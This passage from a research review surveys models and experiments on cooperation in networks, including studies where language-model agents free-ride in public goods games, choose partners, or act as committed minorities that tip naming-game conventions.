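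Under weak selection, with rare mutations and a large population, Cavaliere and colleagues derived the condition for cooperators to do better than defectors in the long run:

$$\frac{b}{c}>\frac{3+3\nu+\nu^2}{2\nu+\nu^2},\qquad \nu=N(1-q)$$

Here ν is roughly the number of ties a newcomer would fail to copy if its role model were tied to everyone. With 100 agents, the required ratio is about 1.07 when *q* is 0.85, but 2.33 when *q* is 0.99 and 15.8 when it is 0.999. When newcomers copy ties almost perfectly, the network becomes so dense that it behaves like a well-mixed population. The formula describes only the long-run balance, not the sudden collapses.

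In *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016) later looked for a warning sign of collapse by introducing a single defector under gradually changing conditions. As the risk of collapse rose, the network took longer on average to eliminate defectors.

*Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* (Akçay, 2018) also lets the tendency to form ties evolve. Each newborn agent has a tie to its parent, inherits some of the parent's ties and forms others at random. Each cooperator loses 0.5 and provides a total benefit of 2, split equally among its neighbours.

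Cooperation spread when random ties were rare, because relatives tended to be neighbours and to share a strategy. But in a cooperative population, almost any additional tie is beneficial. If a cooperator has ten neighbours, an eleventh receives 2/11, or about 0.18, without having to give anything extra. In an article in Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania publication, Akçay compares such a population to a world where "everyone is handing out candy" and there is no reason to be selective. Agents that formed more random ties therefore did better, and their descendants also formed more of them. This gave cooperators more ties to unrelated defectors, and cooperation collapsed.

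Charging agents for each tie could prevent the collapse. A charge of 0.2 would make the eleventh tie in the example unprofitable. But with ten ties each, agents would lose 2 in charges, more than the 1.5 each gains from full cooperation. Akçay found that charges could leave a population more cooperative but worse off on average. Raising the benefit of cooperation could make cooperation less common, because it made random ties more attractive. And if cooperators gave a fixed amount to every neighbour instead of splitting a total, charges did not prevent the collapse.

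In both models, agents lose ties only when someone dies, so they cannot leave a neighbour for defecting. The models therefore show the danger of making ties too freely, as the bots' early introductions did, but they do not show that cutting ties fails. Akçay argues that partner choice would probably erode too, since being choosy is of little use when nearly everyone cooperates, though he did not model this. In the 2013 experiment, people became choosier over time, but their groups still contained many defectors. A better test would introduce a few defectors into a group that had cooperated almost completely for a long time.

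### Language models that choose their partners

Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, gave language-model agents the same kind of choice. Eight agents started with $1.00 each and played 16 rounds, with the same costs and benefits as in the bot experiment. After each round, agents learned what another agent had just done, and could then keep or remove it as a neighbour, or add it if they weren't already connected. The table shows how often agents cooperated when all eight used the same model.

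| Model | Small-world start | Scale-free start | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| Phi 3 | 32% | 40% | 43% |

In groups with two agents of each model, Mistral still cooperated at least 94 percent of the time and Phi 3 at most 37 percent. Overall cooperation was 66 percent on the small-world network, 70 percent on the scale-free one and 76 percent on the random one, and the number of ties grew on all three. In groups with only one model, cooperative models tended to gain ties, while Gemma 3 agents lost them.

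Fardnia and colleagues credit the random network's structure for its higher cooperation. But that network also started with fewer ties, 2.5 per agent in the mixed groups compared with 6.25 on the small-world network, and agents had to defect when they could not afford to cooperate. A cooperator with six defecting neighbours pays 30 cents a round and can afford only three rounds, compared with ten rounds if it has two. The difference in cooperation may therefore come from the cost of having many neighbours.

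Cooperation also depended on the agents' instructions. Agents cooperated 65 percent of the time with neutral instructions, 89 percent when told to maximise their own wealth and 93 percent when told to maximise society's. Telling agents to maximise their own wealth raised cooperation, perhaps because cooperators could attract more partners.

The experiment cannot test that explanation, because it had no comparison group with fixed ties and did not vary how fast ties could change. The researchers also report the average number of ties in the mixed groups, but these averages do not show whether other agents cut ties with Phi 3 because it defected. The models were small and are now old. With only eight agents, the small-world network linked almost every pair from the start, which left little room for choosing partners.

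## What happens when some of the agents are selfish AI models?

A language model may act selfishly because a user tells it to, or because it reasons on its own that free-riding would benefit it. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found signs of the second in models that reason at length before answering. They compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o, which usually answers at once, and o1, which reasons first. Each of four players could keep 100 points or put them in a pot that was doubled and split equally among the players. In a single round, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and o1 in 20.

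Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds, with every possible mix of the two models and 100 runs of each mix. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. GPT-4o's cooperation fell over the rounds, and fell further in groups with more o1 agents. The o1 agents became somewhat more cooperative when grouped with GPT-4o, but not enough to offset GPT-4o's decline. Groups with two agents of each model began with 57.5 percent cooperation and ended below 50 percent.

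Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. Full cooperation for ten rounds would add 4,000 points to a group's total. If the reported earnings are net gains, as they appear to be, the GPT-4o groups achieved about 98 percent of the possible gain and the o1 groups about 19 percent. The o1 agents did best in mixed groups and worst in groups with only other o1 agents.

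Li and Shirado did not say in advance that the game would repeat. A selfish agent that expects a single round should keep its points, so o1's opening choices may reflect only that expectation. But cooperation in o1's groups stayed at about 20 percent even after several rounds with the same partners.

The effect of reasoning also varied between companies' models. In the single-round game, reasoning lowered cooperation from 100 to 2 percent in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only from 99 to 93 percent in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

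In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a way to fight free-riding. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens per round. Each round, they chose individually between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. Four models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of their agents were free-riders, defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. With o1-mini, the average was 5.4 tokens and 69 percent of agents were free-riders.

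More reasoning did not always increase free-riding, however. The average contribution of another model, o3-mini, rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. At high effort, the agents still earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Each contributed token added 0.6 to the group's total, so contributions of 12.6 should have brought average earnings to about 47.5. Punishment probably explains the shortfall, since it removed one token from the punisher and three from the target, while rewards only moved tokens between agents.

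### Newer models in mixed groups

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models in a game with a threshold. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reaches the target of 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*. An equal split of the target is 2 units per player per round, and reaching the target is best for the group when *p* is above one half.

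Four of the five models gave about an equal share at every risk above zero. Four also gave at zero risk, when contributions could benefit nobody. Huynh and colleagues then told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite then gave almost nothing at zero risk, but both still gave about 20 units at a risk of 10 percent. At that risk, a player who gives nothing would keep 36 units on average even if the group fails, while one who gives an equal share keeps 20 at most. Strong risk aversion could explain these contributions, but they show that telling a model to be selfish does not reliably make it maximise its average payoff.

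Qwen3-235B, the most damaging partner in the mixed groups, was not selfish in that sense either. It typically gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but five Gemini agents with one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. After nine rounds of equal shares, the pot holds 108 units. If only five agents give 2 units each in the last round, it ends at 118. With *p* at 0.9, the sixth agent keeps 2 more units but lowers its own expected payoff from 20 to 2.2 and that of each other agent from 20 to 2. A selfish agent that understood the game would have given its 2 units in the last round.

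Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 could still reach the target with the same partner because they usually gave more than was required. Grok's high contributions also encouraged free-riding. In groups with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 10.5 units on average, about half its usual contribution. This did little harm because anything given above the 120-unit target is wasted. When a group gives too much, a free-rider raises its total earnings as long as the group still reaches the target.

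### Groups of up to 256 strategies

These experiments used groups of four to seven. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies that could run in much larger groups. Each model first described a strategy in words and then turned it into code. Half the prompts asked for a Collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a Selfish one, using words such as "self-interested" or "opportunistic". The models wrote 9,216 strategies, at a low reasoning setting to limit costs.

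The strategies played 20 rounds in groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256. They could see how many others had cooperated in earlier rounds, but not who. There were three games:

- In the public goods game, a player keeps 1 point or contributes it to a pot that doubles.
- In the threshold game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes. Players who do not contribute also keep 1 point.
- In the resource game, players harvest a shared stock with restraint or intensively, and the stock regrows from whatever they leave.

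The researchers mixed each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in different proportions and measured welfare on their scale from 0 to 1.

| Game | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Welfare collapses when about 60% are Selfish | Welfare stays good even when all are Selfish | Welfare collapses when about 60% are Selfish, to nearly the worst possible |
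| Threshold | High welfare with up to about 60% Selfish | Up to about 50% | Up to about 55% |
| Resource | High when all are Collective; with a Selfish majority, worse in larger groups | Good for every mix in groups of 4; only about 0.5 in groups of 64 even when all are Collective | Same pattern as Claude |

In the public goods game, Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies generally cooperated as long as a sizeable minority of the others did, so welfare held up until Selfish strategies were a clear majority. In the threshold game, welfare was highest when about half the strategies were Selfish. With fewer Selfish strategies, more than the necessary half of players contributed, and each extra contribution wasted a point.

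Most Selfish strategies allowed some cooperation. A typical one from GPT defects in the first round and starts cooperating only after at least half the others have cooperated for two rounds in a row. If fewer than half cooperate for two rounds in a row, it defects for good. It could cooperate for much of a game among Collective strategies, but when everyone uses it, everyone defects in the first two rounds and then for good. Gemini's Selfish strategies opened with cooperation much more often, which the researchers think is the main reason its Selfish groups did so well.

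### When users copy whoever earns most

The same researchers then simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and either a Collective or a Selfish instruction. The users' strategies played in randomly formed groups. Afterwards, users copied one another's models and instructions, favouring those of users with higher payoffs. The table shows the averages after 2,000 generations.

| Game | Group size | Users with a Collective instruction | Welfare |
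|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 0.65 |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 0.04 |
| Threshold | 4 | 18% | 0.57 |
| Threshold | 64 | 9% | 0.23 |
| Resource | 4 | 56% | 0.91 |
| Resource | 64 | 19% | 0.15 |

In the public goods game, a score of 0.04 means that almost nobody contributed. The 0.23 in the threshold game is no better, since a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 0.24. That score is above zero because the worst outcome is for 31 players to contribute and miss the threshold by one.

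The researchers attribute the difference between small and large groups to the fact that some small groups contain only Collective users, who then earn more than most others and attract imitators. If half the users are Collective, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of them, while a group of 64 almost never does.

The public goods game was also harder in larger groups because contributors got back less of what they put in. The pot always doubled, so a contributor got back half a point for each point they put in when the group had four members, but only 0.03 points when it had 64. The simulation therefore cannot separate the effect of group size from the effect of this lower return. Larger groups still did worse when the researchers changed how often users played or how strongly earnings affected copying.

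Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six agents and varied the size of the population they came from. They used the payoffs from mixed groups to calculate which models would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, everyone belongs to the same group, so whoever gives less always has the higher expected payoff. Copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which gave least relative to its partners. At *p* = 0.9, the resulting groups would reach the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent if each model were equally likely to take over.

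In a population of 30, an agent also competes with members of other groups, so it may fall behind them if it ruins its own group. Copying then favoured Gemini, which gave exactly an equal share, when the risk was moderate or high, but still favoured Qwen when the risk was low. These results held under stronger selection but not under weak selection, and removing one of the models from the comparison could change the winner.

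The two sets of results are compatible because free-riding is easier to hide among the many contributors in a large group, while the harm it does is easier to see in a larger population of small groups. In both calculations, agents are assumed to meet and copy one another at random, so the results don't show whether a selfish model would spread through a network of fixed ties.

### Selfish agents and shared resources

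*Cooperate or Collapse*, published in 2024, includes an early test of a selfish newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents shared a resource for three simulated months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. The agents could talk to one another after each harvest. The average run lasted 6.6 of the possible 12 months, compared with 9.3 without a selfish newcomer. Average earnings per agent fell from 66 units to 34.8, and earnings became much less equal.

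The share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. With five runs for each of three types of resource, that is a drop from eight runs to five, which could easily be chance. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large harvest in its first month. The others then persuaded it to take less, which a selfish agent has good reason to do if it looks ahead.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, found that starting with selfish norms can even help a group survive. Their agents shared a fish stock and had to learn from experience how their fishing effort affected it. In each round they harvested fish, ate a fixed amount, could punish one another, saw how others had fared and voted on a common rule. Some agents started with a selfish norm such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are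 abundant", and others with an altruistic one such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the stock collapsed or any agent starved.

When fish regrew slowly, groups of the larger models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, lasted longer with altruistic norms. Smaller models exhausted the stock early regardless of the norm they started with. When fish regrew quickly, the smaller models often lasted longer with selfish norms, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little to feed themselves. Groups of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, often survived all 50 rounds, especially when they started with selfish norms.

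This advantage of selfishness depends partly on how survival is defined. If even one agent starves, the outcome counts as a failure, even when the lake is full of fish. The starting norm also mattered far less than the choice of model. Where fish regrew quickly, the norm explained about 2 percent of the variation in survival, while the model explained 28 percent.

Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the system in turn. Groups that could vote on a rule but could not learn from more successful members lasted 27 rounds on average, and 38 when they started with selfish norms. Groups that could learn from one another but had no common rule lasted only about 18, hardly longer than groups with neither. The researchers suggest that agents imitated short-term winners. This is consistent with the behaviour of the simulated users above, who copied high earners until cooperation almost disappeared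 in large groups.

### Experiments that vary the network

In all of these studies, every member of a group affected every other member, so they show that selfish agents can do harm but not which ties between members would limit it. Ilami and Heydari varied which agents could observe one another, and Fardnia and colleagues let agents change their ties. Four other studies compare networks.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues placed language models in the two networks from the school experiment in Aragón. They first compared nine models on the lattice. Cooperation varied widely among them, and the researchers chose a version of Llama 4 because it came closest to the students. Its agents cooperated 29 percent of the time on the lattice and 31 percent on the network with unequal ties, eight and nine percentage points less than the students. The type of network made little difference, as with the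 students.

The individual agents behaved less like people. On the lattice, the standard deviation of their cooperation rates was 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for the students, so there were far fewer very selfish or very generous agents. The agents often reacted more sharply to their neighbours' behaviour, and on the lattice, after defecting, they responded in the opposite direction to the students. On the network with unequal ties, reshuffling neighbours every round raised the agents' cooperation to 36 percent, whereas it had lowered the students' cooperation.

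Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random made some results more lifelike, but the agents still responded to their neighbours differently from people. Those responses determine how far one selfish agent's influence spreads. A model chosen because it matches people's average cooperation may therefore mispredict how a selfish minority would affect them. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did not add such a minority.

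The closest test is *NetworkGames*, which placed the same mix of 50 agents on different networks. Each agent had one of 16 personality descriptions. In games between pairs, the eight types described as guided by thinking rather than feeling cooperated 22 percent of the time, and the other eight 76 percent. On the networks, an agent could treat each neighbour differently, unlike the students in Aragón. Cooperation was highest on the regular network and fell as random shortcuts replaced more of the local ties. Cooperation on the scale-free network was generally between these extremes.

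On the scale-free network, changing only the personalities of the hubs, at most a tenth of the agents, raised cooperation from 28 to 67 percent. Some of this increase may come from the hubs' own choices. The network had 96 ties, so agents made 192 choices a round. If five hubs had 12 ties each, they would make 60 of those choices, or nearly a third. Excluding the hubs' choices from the cooperation rate would show how much the hubs influenced the other agents. The agents ran on a small model with 3 billion parameters, and other models exaggerated or flattened the differences between personalities.

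*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) describes 32 agents that were selfish from the start. Each had a neural network that learned by trial and error from the agent's own payoffs, without copying other agents. They played a prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours, at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, knowing only the neighbour's last move. On random networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when more than a fifth of all possible ties existed (about six per agent).

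Son and colleagues conclude that agents cooperate less when they have more neighbours and when the average path between them is shorter. On random and scale-free networks, more ties also shorten the paths, so the two effects are hard to separate. The small-world networks help separate them because the average number of ties stayed at four. Mutual defection remained below 60 percent when the average path was longer than 3.5 steps, but could exceed 90 percent when it was shorter than 3. But the shortcuts that shortened these paths also reduced clustering, which could be the real cause. The b/c rule would favour cooperation on a regular network where each agent has four ties, but it applies to agents that copy successful neighbours, and these agents did not.

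In a separate experiment, the agents could choose partners from the whole population. If they knew who a potential partner was but saw only its last action, mutual cooperation fell below 30 percent. Son and colleagues explain that defectors could then pick out unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliated. When agents could see five or ten past actions, mutual cooperation rose above 50 percent.

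Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, used a network to decide whom each agent cared about. All their learning agents shared one environment, whatever their ties. In the simplest version, an agent's reward was

$$r_i+\sum_{j\in N(i)} r_j$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is what the agent earned itself and the sum covers its neighbours' earnings. An agent without neighbours would be purely selfish.

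One of the games, Cleanup, is a public goods problem. Agents earn rewards by picking apples, which stop growing unless someone clears waste from the water supply. On a star network of five agents, the hub cared about the four others, and each of them cared only about the hub. In all five training runs, the hub only cleaned while the others picked apples. An apple was worth the same to the hub whoever picked it, so it lost nothing by leaving the picking to others.

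Gao and Ventresca then changed the rule for which neighbours agents cared about. When agents cared only about neighbours who formed a triangle with them, agents outside any triangle never cleaned and relied on the cleaning done by those inside. When agents cared about neighbours on the shortest path to the most central agent, that agent became the free-rider. The hub of the star network therefore did all the cleaning under the original rule and almost none under the shortest-path rule.

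Concern for others did not always protect the group. In Harvest, a game about overusing a shared stock of apples, agents could give up 1 unit to take 50 from another. Well-connected agents often learned to do this to those who depleted the stock, even though it reduced their own harvest. On the star network, the hub learned to do so in only two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents attacked one another to get more apples for themselves, and the group earned less than on any other network.

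## How large must a fixed minority be to change the group?

The number of committed agents needed to change a group depends on what the others gain by following them. In a social dilemma, committed cooperators have to win over agents who would gain more by defecting. In a coordination game, where agents gain by matching others, a committed minority has to replace a convention that everyone else benefits from keeping.

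### Committed cooperators in a dilemma

*Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (Masuda, 2012) adds committed cooperators to a very large well-mixed population playing a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earns 1, defecting against a cooperator earns *T*, and any other outcome earns nothing. One agent at a time copies another's strategy, and agents with higher fitness are more likely to be copied. As in Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, fitness is 1 − *w* + *w* × payoff, where *w* is the strength of selection. Let *y* be the number of committed cooperators per ordinary agent, so *y* = 0.1 means ten committed cooperators for every 100 ordinary agents.

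Without committed cooperators, defection takes over. With them, every ordinary agent ends up cooperating if

$$T\le 1+\frac{y}{w}$$

The condition for cooperation to hold comes from considering the last few defectors. Suppose that nearly all of 100 ordinary agents cooperate, alongside ten committed cooperators. A remaining defector has about 110 cooperators to copy, but its strategy can spread only to the 100 ordinary agents. The defector's fitness is 1 − *w* + *wT* and a cooperator's is 1, so cooperation holds as long as 110/100, or 1.1, is at least 1 − *w* + *wT*. The table shows how many committed cooperators this takes.

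| Temptation to defect (*T*) | Needed per 100 ordinary agents when *w* = 0.1 | When *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 2.5 | 15 | 150 |

Smaller minorities still increase cooperation. With ten committed cooperators per 100 ordinary agents, Masuda's equations give 80 percent cooperation among the ordinary agents when *T* is 2.5 and *w* is 0.1, and 20 percent when *T* is 1.5 and *w* is 1. Cooperation rises gradually with the size of the minority. Suri and Watts's planted cooperators also raised other people's contributions without setting off a cascade.

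The result depends heavily on weak selection. Masuda defends this assumption with an experiment in which people failed to copy the most successful player about 30 percent of the time. The results hardly changed when the committed agents behaved like ordinary agents in a tenth of their updates.

However, all the other agents in this model can change strategy. If we add ten fixed defectors per 100 ordinary agents to the ten committed cooperators, with *T* at 1.5 and *w* at 0.1, cooperation among the ordinary agents drops from 100 percent to about 46 percent by the same equations. Committed cooperators can therefore offset a large number of agents who copy success, but they need to be about as numerous as the fixed defectors just to keep the ordinary agents near an even split between cooperation and defection.

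### When does a tipping point appear?

Cardillo and Masuda found a sharp tipping point in the stag hunt but none in the prisoner's dilemma. Much of the difference comes from how strongly their copying rule responds to payoffs. With β at 10 and *T* at 1.5, a cooperator who compares itself with a defector is 148 times as likely to copy as a defector who compares itself with a cooperator. Committed cooperators would have to outnumber ordinary agents by 147 to one to make up for this. With β at 1, 65 committed cooperators for every 100 ordinary agents would be enough to keep cooperation stable once everyone cooperated. When they switched to a copying rule like the one in Masuda's earlier model, a critical mass appeared in the prisoner's dilemma too.

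In the stag hunt, the minority only has to bring the population to the point where cooperating yields a higher payoff than defecting. Cardillo and Masuda calculated that in an infinite population this takes about eight committed cooperators per 100 ordinary agents when β is 1 and about 40 when β is 10. At β = 100 they found no critical mass, because agents hardly ever copied a cooperator whose payoff was still lower than their own.

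Forty per 100 ordinary agents is 29 percent of the whole population, but in their simulations at the same β, the population tipped at about 15 percent. Each simulated agent's earnings came from about ten random games, and luck in those games may have helped cooperation spread. The gap is so large that neither figure is a reliable estimate for a real group.

They also placed committed cooperators at random in networks of 1,000 agents averaging six ties each. Networks lowered the tipping point in the stag hunt only slightly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the scale-free network's benefit mostly disappeared when payoffs were averaged over ties, as one would expect if the benefit came from the hub feedback. In hawk-dove, a tiny committed minority on a scale-free network brought almost everyone to cooperate. When the minority was large, however, some ordinary agents went back to defecting and exploited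 the committed cooperators.

### A few cooperators who arrive together

Cooperators can convert a network without being committed if they start out connected to one another. Miller and Knowles (2016), in *Global Network Cooperation Catalysed by a Small Prosocial Migrant Clique*, simulated public goods games on networks of up to 1,000 agents, with each agent hosting a game with its neighbours. In the simplest version, three cooperators joined a network made up entirely of defectors. The three had ties to one another, and one also formed ties with two random defectors. After joining, they could change strategy like any other agent.

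In a network where the average game had five players, cooperation spread widely if the multiplier was above about 3.5. Two cooperators with a single tie to the network could also start the spread, but one cooperator alone could not.

Miller and Knowles attribute this to the "back-up" that the connecting newcomer gets from its companions. Suppose the multiplier is 4, contributing costs 1, and the two defectors it connects to already have four ties each. The newcomer earns 6.7 from its five games and each defector earns 3.1, so the defectors may copy the newcomer. A lone newcomer with the same two ties would lose 0.3, while its new neighbours would earn 2 each.

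Most of that 6.7 comes from the two games that the companions host. These games have only three players, so with a multiplier of 4, each contributed point returns 1.33 to the player who gave it, and even a purely selfish player would contribute. The newcomers therefore start in a part of the network where there is no dilemma. The result is good evidence that a cluster can succeed where scattered cooperators fail, but it does not show that three cooperators could convert a network in which every game was a dilemma.

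On a network that never changed, the final level of cooperation also varied a lot between runs. When Miller and Knowles repeatedly removed low earners and added new agents, half of them cooperators, all 25 runs at a multiplier of 4 moved to cooperation within 200 generations of the newcomers' arrival. Most runs did so eventually even without the newcomers.

### People who refuse to defect first

In Mao, Dworkin and colleagues' *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), 94 people played up to 400 games over 20 weekdays. Each game lasted ten rounds against a random, anonymous partner. In each round, both players earned 5 points if they both cooperated and 3 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator earned 1.

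Over about the first seven days, players defected earlier and earlier in each game. The trend then stopped, although previous researchers had expected it to continue until nobody cooperated. Thirty-six of the 94 players almost never defected first, even though this earned them less than the others from the second day on. Mao and colleagues call them resilient cooperators. They are conditional cooperators rather than committed ones, because they stopped cooperating once their partner defected.

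That retaliation gives selfish players a reason to wait. Suppose that 40 percent of players are resilient and the selfish ones all start defecting in round 7. A selfish player could instead start in round 6, or cooperate until round 10. Compared with waiting, defecting early earns 4 points more against a selfish partner but 8 points less against a resilient one, so waiting is better by 0.8 points on average. If the others didn't defect until round 9, defecting before them would be better. The start of defection therefore moves a few rounds earlier and then stops shifting. In the experiment, the selfish players' first defection settled at round 8.2 on average.

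Mao and colleagues then simulated selfish agents who learned from their past partners' behaviour. Resilient cooperators needed to make up about 10 percent of the population to stop cooperation from unravelling completely. The payoffs lead to the same figure. If every selfish player defects from the first round, a player who cooperates until the last round loses 2 points against a selfish partner and gains 18 against a resilient one, and so gains points on average if more than one partner in ten is resilient.

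Nobody has yet tested that threshold on people. The researchers did not vary the share of resilient cooperators in the experiment, which depended on who they happened to recruit. The players also had some reason to expect to meet the same people again, which may have made them more cooperative.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment with language models. Five copies of one model played ten-round games with one another. In some groups, two of the five were told to act as resilient cooperators, while the other three were told only to maximise their own score. The table shows how much the two cooperators changed the other agents' cooperation.

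| Model | Change in the others' cooperation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | +14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (reasoning) | +12 |
| Olmo 3 7B (reasoning) | +1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12 |

Jung and colleagues see a difference between models that reason before answering and models that do not. In their other tests, two of the three reasoning models cooperated much less with exploitative partners than with generous ones, while Llama and Gemma hardly distinguished between them. An agent that ignores how its partner responds has no reason to delay defection. But five small models are too few to establish a general difference, and Olmo barely reacted. The planted agents were also more forgiving than the people in Mao's experiment. Their instructions were to punish a defection briefly and then try to restore cooperation, so a defector loses less by exploiting them.

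### Overturning a convention

Conventions include greetings, units of measurement and the names people give to things. Researchers often study them with the naming game, in which two agents each choose a name without seeing the other's choice. They gain points if the names match and lose points otherwise. Neither name is better in itself, so agents only need to predict what their next partner will say.

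A minority smaller than half the population can change the group, because people and programs judge what is common from a few recent encounters, and some of them will have met the minority unusually often. Suppose each ordinary agent in a large, well-mixed population uses whatever name most of its last five partners used. If 10 percent of agents are committed to a new name, fewer than 1 percent of the ordinary agents will have heard it from three or more of those partners, and the name's share settles at about 11 percent. If 25 percent are committed, about a tenth of the ordinary agents switch at first. Others then hear the new name more often, and its share grows from 25 percent to 33, 40, 49 and eventually 100. The tipping point under this rule is about 17 percent.

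Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for a tipping point among people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, ten groups of 20 people earned money for agreeing on a name. Once they had agreed, planted participants began to push for a different name. The *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* describe a fully connected network, so anyone could meet anyone else.

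*The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, in Atlas of Science, reports that planted minorities of 17, 19 and 21 percent had little effect, but those of 25 percent or more changed the whole group's convention. The 25 percent figure is the best human benchmark available, though it comes from a few small groups playing one game. Agents with longer or shorter memories could tip at a different point.

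Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with four language models. Agents gained 100 points for matching their partner and lost 50 for failing to. They were told to maximise their own points and could see only their own last few interactions. The share of fixed agents needed to change the group ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3 (one agent out of 48) to 67 percent with Llama 2 (16 out of 24).

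Part of this range comes from a bias towards one of the two names, which the researchers call the strong convention. The bias could develop even when agents showed no preference at the start. In one test, after a history of failing to match its partner in both of its first two interactions, Llama 3.1 chose the letter M 85 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the letters M and Q in that history, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Small differences like this add up as agents respond to one another. The resulting bias helps a minority that promotes the favoured name, and Llama 3.1 agents even abandoned a weak convention without any committed agents.

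### Where the committed agents sit

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, October 2026) was the first study to measure this critical fraction for language models on a network. It used 10,000 agents. Running a live model for each agent would have cost too much, so the researchers used rules that an earlier team had extracted from Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. For each of 1,365 possible histories, a rule gives the probability that the model would choose each of two words. The agents played with 11 pairs of words, such as "young" and "old".

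The researchers compared four networks: one that was fully connected, one in which every agent had four ties, one with ties spread nearly equally (4.8 on average), and one with ties spread very unequally (8.6 on average, with hubs that had up to 100). Everyone began with the same word except the committed agents, who always used the other one. The critical fraction was the smallest share of committed agents that changed the convention in at least half the runs. The table gives the median over all models and words, in both directions.

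| Position of the committed agents | Very unequal network | Nearly equal network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest ties | 34.9% | 15.4% |

A committed minority placed at hubs never had to be larger than one placed at random, and one placed at random never had to be larger than one placed among agents with few ties. A likely reason is that agents with more ties interact more often. The simulation picks ties at random, so an agent with 50 ties takes part in ten times as many interactions as one with five. On the very unequal network, the median tipping point was 2.5 percent of agents when the best-connected agents were committed, and 35 percent when those with the fewest ties were. Each of these groups fills about 16 percent of all places in interactions, so the committed agents took part in roughly the same share of interactions at the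 tipping point, wherever they were placed. The match is only approximate because the medians cover very different cases, but it suggests that hubs would lose much of their influence if everyone interacted equally often.

The share of committed agents needed to change the convention also varied widely around the medians. In 27 of the 704 combinations of model, word, direction, network and position, at least 95 percent of agents had to be committed. In 15 others, all with Llama, the original convention collapsed without any committed agents. With QwQ and the words "young" and "old", committed agents placed at random on the very unequal network had to make up 99 percent of the population to change the convention in one direction, but only 0.1 percent in the other.

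The next table compares the networks when committed agents were placed at random. "Strong" means these agents had to displace the word that a fully connected population preferred, and "weak" means they had to displace the other word.

| Model and convention to displace | Four ties each | Nearly equal | Very unequal | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, strong | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
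| GPT-4o, weak | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4, strong | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4, weak | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B, strong | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B, weak | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1, strong | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1, weak | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

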